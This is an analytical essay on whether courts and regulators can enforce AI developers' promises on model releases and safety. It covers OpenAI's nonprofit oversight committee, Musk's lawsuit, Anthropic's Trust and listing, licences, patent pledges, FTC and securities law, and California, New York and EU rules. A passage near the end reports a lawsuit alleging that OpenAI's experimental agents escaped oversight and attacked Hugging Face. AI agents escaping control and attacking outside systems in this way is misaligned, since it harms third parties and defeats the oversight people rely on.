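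Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with California's, Rob Bonta. OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after they pressed it. In the recapitalisation of October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the business. It also holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.

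The most important condition for releases lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model passes all of OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee could therefore stop a model because of a danger that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out, such as the model deceiving its users. OpenAI also promised that a contract between the nonprofit and the company would give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

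Two other conditions support this power. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The committee's chair, initially the machine learning professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors receive, so the chair should at least learn about major new products before they launch.

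The committee's power to halt releases predates the restructuring. OpenAI's board set out the committee's authority in September 2024, and California's memorandum confirms that it will continue. OpenAI must now notify California's attorney general before it materially changes that authority.

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring plan, counted 20 concessions. The coalition still thought the result went against OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. That seems fair, since under the original proposal no nonprofit committee would have had any power over the company's releases.

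### What the committee cannot guarantee

The committee may halt a release but is never required to, whatever the test results. The rule about considering only the mission doesn't guarantee a halt either, because directors can find reasons in the mission for releasing a risky model. They might argue that a delay would let a less careful competitor get ahead, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

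The committee's members may also have divided loyalties. When the restructuring took effect, the boards of the nonprofit and the company had the same members, apart from Kolter. OpenAI had a year to arrange for at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Most of the people who can dismiss the company's directors are therefore company directors themselves. California requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each, which is sensible but won't remove the conflict.

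No public evidence shows that the committee has ever ordered OpenAI to hold back a model. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 would have been a natural occasion for such an order, but the company's head of safety systems gave the public explanation. The committee may have been involved, or management may have acted because it knew the committee could step in. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't have to announce the committee's decisions.

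### How the attorneys general can enforce the conditions

California's memorandum is a signed agreement that ends only if both sides consent. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The company's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year.

The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, including a change in the company's control or mission. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal and charge the nonprofit for the reasonable cost. The notice requirement doesn't let the state veto a change, but it gives the state three weeks to ask a court to stop it. The memorandum sets no fines, so a judge would have to decide the penalty for a breach.

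Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025), "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit", and expected California to do the same. The states would have a strong case if OpenAI launched a model that the committee had ordered it to hold back, or stripped the committee of its power without notice. Their case would be much weaker if the committee approved every model, because they would have to show that its members had neglected their duty to the charity. Courts rarely second-guess directors who have read the reports and given their reasons.

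The attorneys general are also elected officials with many other responsibilities. Their willingness to sue could change at the next election, or if OpenAI threatened to move its jobs elsewhere. But because two states can enforce the conditions, OpenAI would have to persuade both not to.

### Why the court never decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promise

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. The main claim in his lawsuit was that Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust, meaning that they had used money given for a charitable purpose for something else. He also claimed that the two had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

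To win, Musk had to show that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that the defendants had violated it. One of OpenAI's lawyers, Sarah Eddy, argued that there was no trust to enforce because the money came without conditions, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk also had to have sued in time, which was the first question on the verdict form.

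The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit, and Musk filed the case in August 2024, so the period it covered began in August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped giving it money directly in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he hadn't known of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its cap on profits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to dismiss the case before trial because the dispute was about facts.

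The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have rejected its finding, but she accepted it and dismissed the claims the same day. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) quotes OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, calling the decision "substantive" rather than technical. The jurors did decide what Musk knew and when, but not whether OpenAI had made an enforceable promise or broken one.

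Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Appeal courts are generally more willing to correct a judge's reading of the law than a finding of fact. Even a successful appeal on timing would probably lead to another trial rather than a ruling for Musk.

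### Why donors struggle to enforce founding promises

Under American law, a donor generally can't sue a charity over how it uses an ordinary gift unless they reserved that right. Enforcement is mainly the attorney general's job. A donor can try to show that a gift had binding terms, but OpenAI's founders expressed their intentions mostly in emails, interviews and blog posts. Even its certificate of incorporation promised open source only "when applicable", and a court would struggle to turn that into a duty to publish a particular model.

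A promise is also hard to enforce when a company moves away from it gradually, because each step may look too minor to sue over until it is too late to sue over the first. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled the new company and that investors' profits were capped. He sued in 2024, and the jury thought he had waited too long.

When a donor wins a case like this, the money goes to the charity. Few people will pay for years of litigation on those terms, and those who will may have other motives. Musk founded xAI, a competitor, in 2023, and OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he was trying to damage a rival. His motive gave the jury a reason to doubt his account of when he discovered the breach, though it didn't make the claim false.

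A future donor could avoid much of this by paying in instalments under a signed agreement. The agreement might require the laboratory to publish the weights of a named model by a certain date. If the laboratory missed the deadline, the remaining money would go to another charity. This would give the laboratory a financial reason to publish, and the donor wouldn't need to prove what the founders had meant years earlier.

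### Who can enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, as OpenAI's business has been since 2025, and has never been a charity. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

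Public benefit corporation status protects directors who want to give up profit for the public's sake. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. Anthropic's directors can likewise delay a profitable model with less fear that investors will sue.

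But the law does little to make directors act for the public. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public who have an interest in the company's stated benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing rule, and in a private company the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, they must own 2 per cent or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

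Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore made it far easier to sue. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November. At that price, 2 per cent of the company is worth about $30 billion, while a $2 million stake is about 22,500 shares. Only a few very large investors could have met the threshold before the listing, but now a modest foundation or a group of wealthy employees could.

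Shareholders who sue would still find it hard to win. A court will accept how the directors balanced profit and public benefit if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A board that releases a risky model after reading a long report on the risks will almost always pass this test. Delaware has had public benefit corporations since 2013, but shareholders have hardly ever tried to enforce the balancing rule in court, and no judge appears to have ordered a company to put its public benefit ahead of profit.

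The few listed public benefit corporations are mostly ordinary businesses, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Their experience is weak evidence about a company that might have to withhold its most valuable product. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule than Anthropic's on safety questions, because they must ignore shareholders' interests, while Anthropic's directors must balance those interests against others. OpenAI's nonprofit also gives the attorneys general a role. They have no comparable role at Anthropic, which relies on a trust instead.

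### What Anthropic's Trust can do

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose directors who would take its public purpose seriously. The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. It has up to five trustees, who must have no financial interest in the company and who choose their own successors. In October 2026 one seat was vacant, and the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

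The trustees do not approve models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. If Anthropic released a dangerous model against their advice, the trustees could replace directors, and the new board could replace the chief executive. That threat might deter management, but when OpenAI's board tried to replace its chief executive in 2023, employees sided with him, and Anthropic's employees might do the same.

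Besides its right to elect directors, the Trust has two direct connections to releases. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that Anthropic's certificate required the company to tell the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The Trust also has the power to approve some Risk Reports. That power could be important, but it is much less secure than the right to elect directors because it comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has rewritten several times.

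The Trust's majority on the board was also fragile. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust were now a majority. On 22 May one of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted that this left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Loops adds that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

The seat was still vacant in late October, so directors the Trust had not chosen could have outvoted those it had for at least five months, during which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched. There is no sign that they did. But the trustees could have restored their majority by filling one seat, and because they left their most important power unused for so long, they are unlikely to be watching management closely.

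### Who can change the Trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and justified this by calling the Trust an experiment that might need correcting. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives one of the two thresholds that applied until November 2025 as 75 per cent of the voting shares, with a minority of those shares left out of the count. The thresholds were meant to rise as the Trust gained power.

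Outsiders couldn't check what remained of this arrangement before the listing. Loops found no provision in the September 2026 certificate for shareholders to override the Trust, and inferred that any such rule must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. A few days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. Anthropic had a decent reason to want a way out of an experiment in an emergency, but much less reason to keep the terms secret, since a commitment can only reassure people who know how easily someone could undo it.

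The listing shifted power towards the seven founders. They now jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. Ordinary investors can't outvote the founders as long as most of the founders agree. If the old 75 per cent rule still applied and the founders' share counted towards it, investors would need the founders' support to change the Trust, while the founders would need only about half of the other votes.

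The listing also gave employees a say over one of the Trust's four board seats. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The Trust needs all four seats for a majority of the seven-member board, so in a serious dispute Anthropic's staff could decide whether it has one. They might be better judges of AI safety than the trustees, but many also own shares that would fall in value if the company stopped releasing models.

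Kingston also worried that the trustees knew more about foreign policy and economic disruption than about losing control of AI systems. Stubbs, who joined later, has long advised the US government on national security, but he is not a specialist in AI alignment either. Anthropic could reply that the trustees' job is to choose good directors and advise them, so they don't need to run safety tests. That is reasonable for routine decisions, but in a dispute over a dangerous model, the trustees would have to judge whether management was giving the directors an honest account of the tests, and some technical knowledge would help a lot.

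Anthropic's founders no longer have to fear that shareholders will vote them out for being too cautious. That removes one source of pressure, but the company still needs money. The Irish Times expected it to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars (*After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026). Zinner reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to help finance it, also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. A supplier can have a lot of influence over a company without controlling any votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023.

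### Which devices reach a release decision

| Device | What it requires | Who can change it | Who can sue | What happened when tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI must publish it and use its principles | OpenAI | The attorneys general, over those two duties | No public test |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control | The nonprofit's directors must serve the mission | The nonprofit's board, with notice to the attorneys general | The attorneys general | The board dismissed Altman in 2023 and had to take him back |
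| OpenAI's safety committee | It may halt a release but never has to | OpenAI, with notice to the attorneys general | The attorneys general | No known order to halt a release |
| Public benefit corporation status | Directors must balance profit against the public benefit | By default, the board and a majority of the votes | Shareholders with a large enough holding | Hardly ever reached a court |
| Anthropic's Trust | Nothing specific on releases, but it can elect most directors | The trustees, and possibly a large majority of shareholders | Unclear from what was public before the listing | Left a seat empty and had no majority for at least five months |

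Only OpenAI's safety committee has a clear legal power to stop a particular model. Anthropic's Trust can influence a release through the directors it chooses or through a policy that the company can rewrite. Public benefit status makes it safer for directors to be cautious but rarely requires them to be.

None of these devices would much help someone relying on a promise of openness. The committee can stop OpenAI from publishing weights but has no stated power to make it publish them. Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open source, but he sought money, dismissals and a new corporate structure, so OpenAI could have kept its models closed even if he had won everything.

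The attorneys general could make the committee's power more credible without writing new safety standards. When OpenAI launches each flagship model, they could ask it to publish whether the committee reviewed the model beforehand, how each member voted and what conditions they set. The committee could still approve a dangerous model, but the public would know which members voted for it.

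## Which release promises can a court or a regulator enforce?

Courts can give fairly good protection to people who already have a model's weights, but much less to people waiting for a model that a developer has promised. California and the European Union now give legal force to some promises of restraint and disclosure, though a developer covered by California's law can usually change what it promised.

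Suppose that in March a developer announces, "We will publish the weights of our next flagship model under Apache 2.0 by 30 September." A start-up that writes software for hospitals already uses the developer's current open model. It spends $2 million preparing its product for the new model and turns down a discount from a company that sells access to a closed model. On 15 September the developer announces that it will keep the new weights private and sell access instead. The start-up has spent $1.2 million of its $2 million on work that is useless without the weights.

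### What a licence secures

The start-up can almost certainly keep using the model it already has. If the developer released that model under the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), it granted everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence. The start-up may copy, change and sell the model if it meets a few conditions, such as passing on a copy of the licence and marking the files it has changed. It also gets a licence to any of the developer's patents that the model needs, but loses that licence if it sues anyone for patent infringement over the model. The developer gives no warranty, so it owes the start-up no repairs or updates.

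Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) gives users less security. The licence lasts until someone ends it under the agreement's terms, but it isn't described as perpetual or irrevocable. Meta can end it if a user breaches any condition, even by forgetting to display "Built with Llama", and the agreement includes no grace period for correcting the mistake. The user must then delete the model.

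Companies whose products had more than 700 million users in the month before Llama 4's release need separate permission to use it, which Meta can refuse. A start-up that grows past the limit later keeps its licence, but it might have trouble selling itself to a company that was already above the limit, because the licence is non-transferable.

It isn't settled whether copyright covers model weights, because a training process produces them, not a person. If copyright doesn't cover them, people who download a model under Apache 2.0 may not need the copyright licence. Meta could still try to enforce its licence conditions as a contract, because users agree to them by clicking "I Accept" or by using the model.

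Neither licence gives anyone a right to the next model. The Llama 4 agreement covers the models that Meta distributed on its download page. Meta never released the larger Behemoth, so nobody received a licence to it. Meta can also write new terms for each release. It used the same 700 million limit in the *Llama 3.2 Community License*, but based the limit for Muse Spark Open on the revenue of companies that host the model.

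### What OpenAI agreed with Microsoft

A contract can cover future models, but the best-known one in the industry limited openness. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement under which OpenAI was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria" (OpenAI, 2025). The companies didn't publish the criteria. These probably capped how capable an open model could be, because Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology at the time, and publishing the best weights would have given everyone what Microsoft had paid for.

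The term permits OpenAI to publish some models but doesn't oblige it to publish any. If OpenAI had promised the public that it would open its best model, Microsoft might have been able to block the release. Anyone relying on an openness promise therefore needs to know what the developer has already promised its investors, but those contracts are mostly secret.

The two companies amended the agreement on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, according to Microsoft (2026). The announcement doesn't mention open weights, so outsiders can't tell whether the capability criteria still apply. Microsoft has less reason to insist on them now that OpenAI can share its technology with others. But it owns a large part of OpenAI and still receives a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, so it would lose money if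 OpenAI's customers switched to free weights.

### A contract that would require a release

A customer could ask for a firmer term. A hospital group that is about to spend $50 million on hosted AI over five years has enough bargaining power to demand one, though most start-ups don't. The contract might include these terms:

- By 30 September, the developer will publish the full weights of the most capable language model it is selling on 1 September, with the code needed to run it, under Apache 2.0.
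- It will give a copy of the weights to an escrow agent, an independent company that holds property until certain conditions are met. If the developer misses the deadline, the agent publishes them.
- The developer may delay for 90 days if two named outside laboratories find that publishing would create a serious danger.
- It pays each customer a fixed sum for every week it is late without such a finding.
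- Any customer can enforce the deadline, and so can any outside developer who registered before a certain date.

The first term identifies the model by rank because a developer could avoid a promise about a named model by never finishing that model or by selling it under another name. The last term makes the obligation harder to cancel. If only one customer could enforce it, the developer could offer that customer a discount to waive it, just as Schelling's house seller could pay to cancel the buyer's bet.

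Money alone may not be enough to make the developer publish. American courts generally won't enforce an agreed payment that is meant to punish, so the sum has to be a reasonable estimate of the customer's loss. Suppose keeping the weights private would cost each of 30 customers $1 million and earn the developer $50 million a year. The developer could pay all 30 in full and still be $20 million better off in the first year.

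An escrow agent that holds a model's weights can publish them without the developer's help. Software buyers have long used escrow to get a supplier's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. A leading model's weights are a more attractive target for thieves, so the agent would need security as good as the developer's. A customer could instead ask a judge to order the release. Judges do this only when money would not be adequate compensation, and many would hesitate if the developer argued that publishing was dangerous.

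### Relying on a promise without a contract

The start-up in the example has no contract with the developer, but under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, American courts can sometimes enforce a promise even if the person who made it got nothing in return. In California, the start-up would have to show that the developer made a clear promise, that its own reliance on the promise was reasonable and foreseeable, and that it suffered a loss as a result.

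The promise in the example is clear because it identifies the model, the licence and the date. Zuckerberg's August 2026 promise of "some" open models "soon" would probably not be clear enough. The start-up can also prove that it relied on the promise, using invoices for the work and a record of the discount it refused.

The start-up would find it harder to show that relying on the promise was reasonable. The developer's lawyers would ask why a company spent $2 million because of an announcement without asking for a written agreement. They would also look for a sentence in the announcement saying that plans might change, and if they found one, the start-up would probably lose.

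If the start-up won, the court could limit the award to what justice requires. The start-up would most likely get back the $1.2 million it had wasted, and perhaps something for the lost discount. It probably wouldn't get the weights. A lawsuit like this could easily cost several hundred thousand dollars, so many start-ups would sensibly spend the money on switching to another model.

Almost nobody could use promissory estoppel to enforce a restraint promise, because the claimant must have relied on the promise. An engineer who took a lower salary at a company because it had promised to pause might have a claim, but would have to prove what the alternative job would have paid. People living near a laboratory have more to lose from a reckless release, but the company's safety framework didn't lead them to change their plans. The jury in Musk's case against OpenAI decided only that he had sued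 too late, so the verdict gives little guidance on such claims.

### What happened to patent pledges

Patent pledges are the closest precedent that courts have tested. In a patent pledge, a company publicly promises not to enforce certain patents, or to license them on reasonable terms. In 2014, Tesla promised not to sue anyone who used its electric car patents in good faith. The law professor Jorge Contreras has collected many such pledges and studied which are enforceable.

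Contreras found promissory estoppel poorly suited to patent pledges because each company trying to enforce one has to prove that it knew of the pledge and acted on it. In *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* (2015), he proposed that courts presume reliance when a company makes a pledge to a whole market. He borrowed the idea from securities law, where courts often presume that investors relied on a company's public statements because those statements affect the share price. The company making the pledge could still try to prove that nobody had relied on it.

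This would help the start-up with one of the elements it has to prove, and it suits open models quite well. Many companies choose a model because other people have built tools for it, and the promise may have influenced those people even if the companies never read it. But Contreras was proposing a change in the law, and courts haven't generally adopted it.

Courts have enforced pledges that companies made to standards bodies, which agree on how devices should work together. Motorola had promised two of these bodies that it would license certain wireless and video patents on reasonable terms. In 2013 a jury in Seattle awarded Microsoft about $14.5 million because Motorola had broken that promise, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2015. The courts treated the promise as a contract between Motorola and the standards bodies, and they let Microsoft enforce it even though Microsoft wasn't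 a party to it. AI developers could make their release promises enforceable in a similar way by signing an agreement with an industry body or a foundation that allows outsiders to sue.

A regulator can also enforce a pledge after a change of owner. In 1994 National Semiconductor promised to license a networking technology for a one-time fee of $1,000. The patents later passed to a company called Negotiated Data Solutions, which demanded much more from firms that by then depended on the technology. In 2008 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the company honour the old offer, although two of the five commissioners disagreed. The case suggests that a new owner or chief executive may not be free to ignore a predecessor's promise.

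A company can keep a patent pledge by doing nothing, and if it sues someone anyway, the court can reject the claim. But to keep an openness promise, an AI developer has to hand over something that only it possesses, and courts are more reluctant to order that, especially if the details of the promise are vague. The pledge cases are therefore a better guide to what would happen if a developer tried to stop people from using weights it had already published.

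### When a broken promise is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision. A promise can be deceptive if the company never meant to keep it.

The start-up's case depends on when the developer changed its mind. If the developer sincerely planned in March to publish the weights and dropped the plan in September, it probably deceived nobody. If internal emails show that it had already decided in February to keep the model closed, the announcement was a lie. Outsiders can rarely get such emails without a lawsuit or an investigation. The start-up can't sue under section 5 in any case, because only the FTC can enforce it.

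The FTC has also objected to companies that change a promise after people have acted on it. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, told customers that it wouldn't share their personal information. It rented the information to marketers anyway, then revised its privacy policy. In 2004 the FTC treated it as unfair to apply the new policy to information customers had provided under the old one. By the same logic, a developer could change its release plans for future customers, but it might be acting unfairly if it broke a promise to release a model's weights after using that promise to sell long subscriptions.

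State attorneys general have similar powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used them on 16 November 2026 to sue OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested experimental models "under strict control and with constant oversight". But according to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

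*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. That may be true, and it could matter when the court decides whether OpenAI was careless, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI overstated how well its testing was supervised. If California wins on that claim, developers will have a strong reason to describe their precautions more accurately or to say less about them.

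Even a state can struggle to get the facts, and a start-up would have a much harder time. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta's office complains OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

Florida had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). It is mostly about harm from ChatGPT. Both lawsuits concern what OpenAI told people about the safety of its work, and neither would make the company publish or withhold a particular model.

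### What investors can sue over

When a company misleads people, its shareholders have stronger rights than the public. In the US, they can sue a listed company that knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important, if they traded on it and lost money when the truth came out. The Securities and Exchange Commission can sue too. It accused the Brazilian mining company Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams before one collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle in 2023.

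A company's usual defence is that its statement was puffery, meaning that it was too vague for any investor to rely on. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after breaking the company's ethics code, shareholders argued that the company had misled them by praising its high standards. A federal appeal court rejected the claim in 2017 because a code of ethics expresses a company's hopes and doesn't guarantee that everyone will obey it. A court would probably treat "We are committed to open source AI" the same way, but "We don't release a model until outside experts have tested it" is a statement of fact, and investors could sue over it if it were false.

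Anthropic has taken on more legal risk by listing its shares. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over an important false statement in the registration document without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. American law gives companies' forecasts special protection, but not in initial public offerings.

Companies respond by promising investors little and warning them about many risks. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). After a close reading of the filing, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to accept real costs for safety, and that it wouldn't slow frontier AI development on its own. Such a filing gives investors few promises of restraint to sue over,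 whatever Anthropic's leaders intend.

Securities law is a particularly bad way to enforce a promise to release models openly. A start-up that relied on the promise but owns no shares in the developer can't sue. Shareholders can, but they have lost nothing if the share price rises because the developer has decided to charge for its best model.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California gave safety frameworks legal force with Senate Bill 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026. Its strictest rules cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the text quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds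 for catastrophic risk and what it does when a model reaches one.

When a law requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, the developer breaks the law if it releases a model before outside experts have tested it, after promising in the framework not to.

The developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of one. The report must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outsiders were involved. Before SB 53 existed, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its first safety information on the model 22 days later. A large developer that did the same now would probably be violating the law. SB 53 has no general exception for products that a company calls experimental, though developers may disagree with the state about when a limited test becomes a release.

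SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about how well they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the idea behind California's SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Companies know most about their own models, so the state lets them design their precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, which officials can check. This is a reasonable approach while the science is changing fast. But Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers removed stronger safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. SB 53 doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model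 unless the developer's own framework does.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. If a court upheld all three violations that the Midas Project alleged over OpenAI's missing risk ratings, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much in about 80 minutes. The fine may still deter a developer from leaving out a report, because leaving it out saves little, but it won't deter a developer that would lose hundreds of millions of dollars by delaying a release.

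### The developer can still rewrite its framework

A developer that wants to avoid breaching its framework can change it. SB 53 requires the developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. The developer could weaken a threshold on 1 June, release a model on 2 June that would have failed the old threshold, and explain the change on 1 July. It would have to publish its risk report on 2 June, so a careful reader might notice the change sooner. A court might decide that the developer had to follow the published framework until it published a replacement, but the law is unclear on this.

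SB 53 therefore couldn't have stopped Anthropic in February 2026 from withdrawing its promise to pause. Anthropic published its reasons at the same time as the new policy, which is more than the law requires. The law may not have covered the promise, because Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI likewise keeps its older Preparedness Framework alongside the one it published to comply with the law, so a company can make its boldest promises in a document that no regulator enforces.

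Vague wording can also let a developer escape enforcement. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models so good at hacking. OpenAI denied breaking the law, arguing that the framework required them only for models that could also work alone for long periods. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had meant by the requirement, and OpenAI could fix the wording in the framework's next version.

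A legislature could fix much of this with a waiting period. Changes that made a framework stricter could take effect at once, while changes that weakened it would take effect 90 days after publication, unless a regulator agreed that the old rule was mistaken. A developer could still correct a bad test, but it couldn't weaken a rule in the same week the rule became inconvenient. The regulator would need enough technical staff to judge whether a rule was really mistaken. Companies would probably complain that 90 days is a long time in this industry, but the delay is partly intended, because a promise that a developer can weaken sooner than that gives little assurance.

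### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which lawmakers amended to resemble SB 53, doesn't include that ban. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents, and creates an office to oversee developers. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

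The European Union goes further by imposing some duties regardless of what a developer has promised. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, has been able to fine companies since 2 August 2026.

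The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to show how companies could comply. Signatories must set measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, and must not go ahead with a model if they find its risks unacceptable. They also send the Commission a safety report on each model, usually by the time it launches. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

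| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules for the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Must the developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the Code; all must reduce systemic risks |
| Can it weaken the framework? | Yes, with a published justification | Yes, with a published justification | Yes, but it must still meet the legal duties |
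| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can officials stop a release? | Not under this law | Not under this law | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The largest European fine for the company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, enough to influence a decision about a valuable model. The power to withdraw a model could matter even more, though mainly for hosted models, since nobody can recall published weights.

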